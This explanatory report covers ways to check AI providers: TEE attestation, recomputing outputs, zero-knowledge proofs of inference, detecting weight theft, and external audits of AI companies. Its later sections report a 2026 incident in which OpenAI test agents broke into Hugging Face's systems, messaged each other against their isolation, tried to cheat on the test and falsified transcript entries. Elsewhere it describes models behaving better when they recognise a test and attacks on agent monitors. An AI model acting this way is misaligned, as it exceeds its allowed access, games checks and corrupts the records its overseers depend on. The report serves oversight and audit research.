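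An artificial test sent about 181 instructions for each step of writing an answer. Confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. Recording the instructions in advance and sending them as a single package reduced this to 1.04 times as long. Training a model across eight GPUs was still 10 to 13% slower, because the GPUs have to exchange a lot of encrypted data.

The difference matters to customers. Suppose the company in the earlier billing example pays $11,500 a month, and its provider raises prices just enough to make up for lost output. A 3% loss would add about $356 to the monthly bill. A 17.5% loss would add about $2,439, which is more than the 20% token overcount would add.

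None of these studies tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee holds, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. Still, even in the slower results, the protection slowed models less than cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware, which, according to MIRI, slow a model by several orders of magnitude.

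### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A provider doesn't want to hand over its model's weights to an auditor, who in turn wants to keep the test questions secret so that the provider can't train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposed running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that neither side has to share the weights or the questions with the other.

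The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and questions. A trusted execution environment (TEE) then starts from publicly known software and attests to a fresh encryption key. The provider encrypts the model's weights with this key and sends them to the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test. The TEE decrypts both, runs the test in a sealed-off area and releases only an overall score. A signed statement containing the score and hashes of the model and the test goes into a public log.

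When a customer later uses the model, another trusted execution environment (TEE) checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the customer's prompt, the model and the audit score. If the answer is harmful, the customer can use this statement to show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The method worked, but it was slow because Amazon's TEE had no GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it is for an ordinary processor compared with a GPU, without the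 extra cost of the TEE.

The researchers expected a version with a confidential GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary processing. Judging by later measurements on Nvidia's chips, it could cost much less for a model that fits on one GPU.

They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. They attribute the difference to the compression and to a shorter limit on the text the model could handle. Their method lets a provider audit a compressed model and then serve the full one, on the grounds that the two are close enough. The 7.5-percentage-point gap is a good reason for the log to state which version the auditor tested.

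When the questions are kept secret, the public can see the score but can't tell whether the test was any good, because an easy test produces just as valid a signature as a hard one. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In both cases, the attestation would correctly report the score but wouldn't show whether the model is safe.

### Physical attacks and the chip makers

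The signature on an attestation report can be trusted only if the signing key has stayed secret. Someone who steals the key can produce a report that passes the customer's check even though the software isn't running in a TEE. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to recover secrets, including attestation signing keys, from TEEs on recent Intel and AMD processors. Other researchers had published related attacks on older types of memory a few weeks earlier.

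The attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. That is a fair answer for a customer who mainly fears hackers on the internet, but it is less reassuring for one who wants to check up on the provider, because the provider, or the cloud company it rents from, controls the building where the server is kept.

Companies that use TEEs handle this risk differently. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk. It also warns that observers can still see the timing and size of requests and which model the customer uses. Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure their data centres while the hardware matured.

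Apple designed its system assuming that a skilled attacker might get hold of a server. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors Apple's checks when the machines reach the data centre. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. These measures protect against outsiders and rogue employees better than against Apple itself, because Apple makes the chips and issues their certificates.

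Using processors from an independent company separates those roles, but customers then have to trust the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' TEEs, so that people can choose which signature to believe. But every TEE would then hold the weights and the test questions, so breaking any one could expose both.

Publishing the attacks probably helped customers more than it hurt them, even though server owners can't simply install a patch for a hardware weakness. Customers now know to ask who has physical access to the server, information the attestation report doesn't include.

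### When nobody can see the misuse

A system that keeps the provider from reading prompts also protects people who use the model to plan a crime. It can hide ordinary faults too. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and no way for engineers to log in remotely, even during an outage. Nvidia's diagnostic tools switch off much of their tracing in confidential mode so that they can't leak protected data. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's search for its 2025 faults even though its engineers could read the conversations that users submitted.

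Courts also lose access to users' conversations when a provider can't read or keep them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that a lawsuit by the New York Times forced OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Many of those users would probably be glad if OpenAI had been unable to hand over their chats, but a person harmed by a model might need such records as evidence.

OpenAI argues that some of the most serious misuse becomes visible only across several conversations, for example when someone keeps probing the safeguards. In August 2026, it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that detects such patterns. When the system finds one, the customer gets a full alert, but OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI's staff can't see the flagged content, except for images of suspected child sexual abuse. Anthropic's new protection for businesses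 also sends alerts directly to the customer.

This works well when an employee misuses a company's account and the company wants to stop it, but less well when the customer itself is misusing the model. OpenAI can still restrict the account, but it has only a category and a severity rating to act on unless the customer agrees to share more. An innocent customer has a good reason to share the conversation and appeal, but a guilty one doesn't. If the automatic system misses something, OpenAI's staff can't go back and look for it.

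Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, acknowledges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that some of this is unsolved, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

A provider could put the safety filter inside the TEE with the model. Anthropic has suggested that its loader might refuse to run a model without a signature from a safety classifier. Attestation could then show that every request had passed through the filter, without anyone at the company reading the requests.

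Customers need to know that a filter for harmful requests doesn't copy their prompts, but its exact settings should stay private. The provider could publish the code that handles the data and list only a hash of the filter's settings and weights. An auditor could examine the settings and weights in private and confirm that they match the hash. The auditor could also send harmful test requests through the live service and count how many the filter misses, without reading anyone else's conversations.

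## Checking outputs by recomputation and by cryptographic proof

With attestation, customers have to trust a chip maker and whoever has physical access to the server. Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs avoid this. In recomputation, someone who has the model's weights reruns a sample of requests. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a particular set of weights produced the answer, without revealing the weights. Rerunning a sample takes much less computation than generating proofs, but somebody outside the provider's control needs a copy of the model.

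### Why the same request gives different numbers

Chips keep only a few significant digits of most numbers in a model and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and gets 100 again at the next step. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

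The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with the randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers.

A checker can stop these differences from piling up by feeding the prompt and the provider's answer into the model together, rather than generating a new answer. In one pass, the model calculates its prediction at every position, given the provider's text up to that point. This also saves money, because a chip can process a finished text three to five times as efficiently as it can generate one.

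### Fingerprints of a model's internal numbers

For each token, a model calculates long lists of internal numbers, called activations. A provider could save them for a checker to compare, but for a small Llama model, the last layer's activations alone take up 262 kilobytes per 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to a 258-byte fingerprint. Once every 32 tokens, it keeps only the 128 largest activations from the last layer and packs their positions and values into the coefficients of a polynomial. The company in the earlier billing example receives 440 million output tokens a month, whose fingerprints would fill about 3.5 gigabytes.

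The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Chips store each value as a power of two multiplied by a few digits. The checker recalculates the 128 values and accepts the answer if no more than 38 have a different power of two and the digits of the rest are close enough. In the experiments, honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatched powers of two, while runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, and each check took about 81 milliseconds.

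The fingerprint is worse at detecting small changes in precision. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model. A bigger problem is that the fingerprint shows only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run it through the advertised one to get a valid fingerprint, and still save money because processing text costs less than generating it.

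### Checking tokens with a shared random seed

The main method in *DiFR* closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score. Many serving programs then add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. A formula generates these random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so a checker who knows the seed can recreate them. This leaves the provider almost no choice of token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched.

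When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far it fell short:

gap = highest total − total for the provider's token

Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "large" and 7.30 for "big", and the provider sent "big". Rounding could easily explain the 0.01 gap. If the provider had sent a token with a total of 4.10, the gap would be 3.21, which is much harder to explain.

The checker averages the gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, this average separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting when only the model's working memory of the conversation had been compressed to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one Qwen model, when the checker had to allow for different chips, the standard test couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 even with 10,000 tokens.

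A second version compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needs 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC, but it also can't identify which model generated the text.

In November 2025 the researchers tried the token test on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. They turned off random sampling, so they didn't need a seed. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with the precision each advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by running the right model only when a customer turns off random sampling. Customers can check ordinary traffic only if the host lets them set the seed and explains how it uses that seed.

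Exact reruns would leave even less room for cheating. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced a model's output down to the last bit by imitating several Nvidia chips in software. With an exact match, the rounding errors are evidence of which chip and software the provider used. The checker needs the right information about the original run, so the provider would have to keep more detailed records. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a related program, Hawkeye, that exactly reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

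### How many answers to check

The checker doesn't have to rerun everything. Suppose that a share r of a provider's answers is bad. An answer chosen at random is good with probability 1 − r, and k answers chosen independently are all good with probability (1 − r)^k. The chance of catching at least one bad answer is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If 1% of answers are bad and the checker wants a 95% chance of catching at least one, then 0.99^k, the chance that k randomly chosen answers are all good, must be no more than 0.05. This takes 299 checks, whether the provider answers 100,000 requests a month or 100 million. If 10% of answers are bad, 29 checks are enough, and if 0.1% are bad, it takes 2,995. As the fraction of bad answers, r, falls, the number of checks grows roughly as 1/r, much more slowly than the 1/r² of the average-based tests on text alone.

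For the company in the billing example, 299 requests contain about 1.6 million tokens. At its provider's input price, having a model read them would cost about $8.

The formula assumes that each check is reliable. If a check catches only 80% of bad answers, the share of answers that are both bad and caught falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the checker needs 373 checks. False alarms are a bigger problem, because if a check wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 299 checks on an honest provider will raise at least one false alarm 95% of the time. *DiFR* recommends judging 5,000 to 10,000 tokens together when a check uses only tokens, which is more than most answers contain. The figure of 299 therefore suits activation fingerprints or very long answers better than short chats.

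The provider also mustn't know which answers will be checked until it has sent them. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network of independent AI hosts with a public log that holds a receipt for each job. After the deadline for logging receipts, a new random number becomes public. A hash of the receipt and this number determines whether an auditor checks the job. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the network's operator can't secretly exempt a favoured host from checks.

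### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second copy of the model. The provider, called the prover, first publishes a commitment to its weights, typically the root of a Merkle tree, so that it can't later change them without being noticed. The prover turns the model into an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. It then runs the circuit on the customer's prompt and records every intermediate result.

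The customer's software, called the verifier, could check each step, but that would take as long as running the model and would reveal the weights. Instead, the prover encodes its results as polynomials and commits to them. If a result is wrong, at least one polynomial will differ from what the circuit requires. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier tests one point chosen at random from N, the chance of missing the difference is at most d/N. With a degree of one million and 2^124 points, that chance is less than one in 10^31.

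The prover usually calculates the test points from a hash of its own commitments, so it can produce the proof without the verifier being online. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover mixes in random numbers so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

The equations have to hold exactly, which is difficult with rounded decimals. Most proof systems therefore use a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version to customers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) found that a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token as most likely as the original did at 86.3% of positions. The loss in quality may be small, since whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

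A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed weights belong to the advertised model. In a system like Sable, anyone can calculate the commitment for an open-weight model and compare it with the provider's. With a closed model, customers learn only that the provider is still using the weights it committed to, unless an auditor has tested the model behind that commitment.

### How far the cost has fallen

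In 2024, zkLLM could prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model in 803 seconds. *DiFR* gives this as the time to produce the proof, but Ong and colleagues give it as the time to check it. *DiFR*'s reading fits better with *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which found that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a smaller model and 2.4 seconds to check it.

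Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One pass of the model | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4, 401 billion weights | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 seconds | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | 141 MB | No |

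Anthropic and its academic partners built FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using it to detect when a routing service swaps models or an attacker changes the text on its way to the user. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a rival method, gives the proving time in the table and reports that checking the proof takes another 21 seconds.

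Processing prompts in batches of 24 reduces FlashProve's proving time to about 9 seconds per prompt. But by default each proof covers only one token, so proving a 400-token answer this way would take about an hour on one GPU. An optional setting checks every token of a finished answer against a looser standard. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve uses 71 to 93 times the computing resources an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

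Sable proves a whole answer, including the random choice of tokens and the point where it stops. A 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents. Proving all 100,000 monthly requests in the billing example would add $6,400 to a bill of $11,500, while proving a random 299 would add about $19. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits hosts of open-weight models.

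Some methods that need less computation also reveal part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks a sampled path through the model in about 12 milliseconds, but its proof includes the weights along that path. *Maverick* lets a customer check Llama 4 with 3.3 gigabytes of stored data, including a 2.1-gigabyte table from the model.

Song proposes proving random pieces of the calculation behind each answer, which lets the provider serve its normal model instead of a whole-number version. If half the pieces are bad, five samples should catch a cheat 97% of the time. But the provider makes the proof in private and can keep trying until the sample misses every bad piece. Song therefore uses 105 samples for each kind of check. Each attempt to cheat then succeeds with probability 2^−105, and the chance that any of 2^64 attempts succeeds is at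 most 2^−41.

Under the default settings, however, a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. The prototype needed 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so it is still far from able to check the largest commercial models.

### Who could hold a closed model's weights

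Recomputation will probably continue to need less computation than cryptographic proof for some time, but a customer of a closed model can't do it. Song points out that the checker needs the weights, the random seed and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Someone other than the customer would have to hold these.

A regulator could demand the weights by law and penalise a provider that handed over the wrong ones. The regulator would need expensive chips, specialist staff and enough security to guard several companies' most valuable files in one place. Many customers wouldn't want a government agency to read their prompts, even a small random sample.

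An escrow agent is an independent company that holds something valuable under terms both sides accept. It could specialise in this work and serve several providers, and its contract could forbid any other use of the weights. But the provider would probably pay the agent's fees, which would give the agent a reason to avoid awkward findings. Giving the agent the weights would also create one more copy that a thief could steal.

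A sealed machine would keep the weights inside a TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues proposed for their audits, and rerun the sampled requests there. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system of this kind that checks sampled parts of a closed model's calculations. Customers would again have to trust a chip maker, but only for the checking machine. That machine can be slow and cut off from the internet, and an outsider could watch over it far more easily than over a whole data centre.

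The sealed machine looks like the best of the three for routine checks, preferably with a regulator entitled to inspect it. If a provider keeps no prompts or answers, though, nobody can rerun them later. Customers could keep their own copies and submit them for checking, but the provider would still have to supply the seeds and hidden instructions.

### Using the same check against weight theft

Providers have their own reason to build a checking machine, because an attacker who controls a server could smuggle the model's weights out inside ordinary answers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the server can send one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice with a customer account can collect the hidden data.

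*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence based on the same comparison of tokens under a known seed. The provider logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated server reruns a random sample. Because the seed nearly determines each token, an attacker has few opportunities to choose a different one without standing out. In tests on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, this limited the data an attacker could hide in answers to less than 0.5% of what they could otherwise send. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.

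False alarms were a serious problem in later tests. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one token that the rerun didn't reproduce. When set to raise an alarm at the first highly suspicious token, the 2025 method eventually flagged nearly all honest traffic. Their own test adds up evidence over many answers and raised no false alarms in the experiments, but it missed some slow leaks.

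The same server can also reveal faults and substitutions, because its rerun won't match answers produced by a compressed model or by buggy token-picking code. Rinberg and colleagues recommend using it to find bugs as well as theft. A provider that built such a server for security would already have much of what an outside auditor needs, including a trusted copy of the weights and a tamper-evident log. The auditor could choose the sample and receive only the number of mismatches.

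But the security version assumes that the logs and the checking server can be trusted, and a dishonest provider would control both. The provider could load the cheaper model onto the checking server too, and every answer would match. An auditor would therefore have to compare the logged answers with the ones customers received, and the checking server's weights with a commitment that the provider published earlier.

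## Auditors inside the company

Cloud companies already let outside auditors in, but mostly to examine ordinary business controls. When customers ask an AI provider for evidence of good security, they often receive a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on how the company protects its systems and data. These reports contain almost nothing about how the provider's models behave. Researchers have therefore proposed much deeper audits, and a few AI companies began to try them in 2026.

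### What the usual certificates cover

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria for SOC 2. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company also describes its own controls, such as rules about who can log in to a server and who has to approve a software change. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of those controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether staff followed them over a period, usually three months to a year.

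Companies normally show the full report only to customers and business partners who sign a nondisclosure agreement. They can publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, which omits the auditor's tests and results.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, has given people responsibility for it, assesses the risks of its systems and keeps reviewing these arrangements. Anyone can see the certificate, but companies seldom publish the audit report behind it.

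Neither standard sets a pass mark for a model's behaviour. An ISO auditor can confirm that a company assessed the risk of its model helping with a cyberattack, and that a manager signed the assessment, without testing whether the model would help. A SOC 2 auditor visiting Anthropic in August 2025 might have found that every software change was approved, even though three faults were making Claude's answers worse at the time. The certificates are more useful for claims that can't be checked from a model's answers. For example, a Type 2 report that covers privacy is reasonable evidence that a company deletes its logs on schedule.

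Since 2026 companies have been able to pair SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). AIUC-1 examines behaviour more directly than SOC 2 because it calls for tests, such as attempts to make an agent leak data. But those tests apply to a finished product, which a business may have built on another company's model. They show little about how the model's developer trained it or uses it internally.

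### Why prompts and answers are too little

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that black-box access is inadequate even for testing behaviour directly, because the auditor has to guess which prompts will make the model misbehave. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular string of eight lower-case letters, an auditor who tries a million of the roughly 209 billion possible strings has about one chance in 200,000 of finding it.

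An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a bad answer, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. A refusal shows only that the safeguards held for that prompt, whereas the extra training gives some idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. Researchers call access to the weights "white-box" and more limited access, such as to log probabilities or some of the model's internal numbers, "grey-box".

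Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the company's training data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor can use these to check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make a good score meaningless.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, but developers use new models internally long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

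None of this guarantees a good audit. Tools for interpreting a model's internal numbers are still immature, and an auditor can receive more material than they can review. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and says auditors "need access to people, primarily."

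### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the company as a whole. The last column of the table is inferred from what auditors leave unchecked at each level.

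| Level | Basis for the findings | Feasible in January 2026? | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information about a particular system | Yes, the best existing assessments reached it | Facts the company left out; problems elsewhere in the company |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers | Records the auditor didn't know to ask for; deliberate concealment |
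| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and procedures | No | A careful, well-organised deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | No | Honest mistakes; dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for |

The fourth level is demanding because an auditor who relies on records the company controls can't rule out deception. The auditor would have to know that the logs are complete and that the company has no undeclared servers. Attested hardware and tamper-evident logs would help establish that the logs are complete. They might also help rule out undeclared servers if the auditor could count the chips.

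Audit findings at all four levels can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would thoroughly review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, while automated checks would run continuously. Auditors who visit for a few weeks can therefore say little with confidence about the company's systems beyond that period.

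Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out AI audits and would gain if audits became more common. But the paper also proposes a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

### METR's review of four companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried a company-wide assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It examined the danger that AI agents working inside a developer might set up their own operation without any human knowing or permitting it, which no customer could observe.

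According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR combined this with its own tests and published material, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

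METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts could be published, and METR then wrote a single public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR describes as an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

Most of the evidence about monitoring came from the companies. The exception was a three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR employee tried to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. It uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which METR thought would have been "highly non-obvious" to anybody without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Prompts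 sent through a public API would not have revealed that weakness, so the finding is good evidence for the case Casper and colleagues made.

METR says the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies robustly to account. A participant could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. A company with something embarrassing to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave, so readers can't treat the four companies as a fair sample of the industry. METR also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, so the report would give little help to a customer choosing between Google and OpenAI.

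The pilot probably falls between the first two levels of Brundage and colleagues' scale. It covered more than a single system, but METR still had to accept much of the companies' information without verifying it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their access in unusual detail.

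The auditors and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded two things OpenAI had reported in a public talk: agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The three investigators on site also couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, how far the break-in had gone, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company was investigating and repairing the damage. They therefore couldn't check OpenAI's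 statement that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident.

Wijk and colleagues expected to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, for six days in total. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the search could easily have missed agents that knew about the attack but didn't take part. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

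The extra visits changed what they understood. Until the third one, they thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. A report written after the planned two days would have contained that mistake.

They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They also couldn't look directly at the data in OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more of it and often got it.

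An investigator who has to request data needs a way to check that the data is complete. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 supports that claim only if nearly every search succeeds. If all 100 had succeeded, the investigators could have been 95% confident that they were missing no more than 3%. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check couldn't reveal an agent that was missing from both.

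The records could also have misled the investigators even if OpenAI was honest, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones they had missed. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches of activity, and none recorded the time of individual actions. OpenAI said it had removed nothing, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. An auditor of AI agents therefore needs logs that neither the company nor the agents can alter.

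The amount of text was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read one million. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. They saw no case of it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. A rival company's model would have been more independent, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided both problems, if a good enough one was available.

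The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill, and the investigators write that they were aware they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident.

Even so, the investigators established facts that no outsider could have learned from the public product. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how to cheat on the test. The evidence for these findings is strong because the investigators could trace the messages to the agents that wrote them. They had no such evidence about the state of OpenAI's safeguards.

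### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. To show that the slowdown was real, he proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access.

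Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needed protection. They said AI companies shouldn't own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on their findings. They also wanted each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them speak directly to its board. Finally, they asked for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.

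OpenAI published its own priorities for safety assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company built them around "safety claims", which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test, and "safety cases", which combine such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff met the conditions it depends on. They would also look for training methods that reward deception. A second area of work would be testing the safeguards with grey-box access.

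Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also favours testing developers' claims. An auditor can prove a specific claim wrong, which is hard to do with a general promise to be careful. But the developer writes the claims, so they are unlikely to cover dangers it hasn't thought of. OpenAI says it wants assessors to look for those dangers too. To do so, assessors will need time and access that aren't tied to any particular claim.

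The first arrangements were narrower than the promises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff who aren't on an approved list |
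| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would let readers judge how much the refusals mattered.

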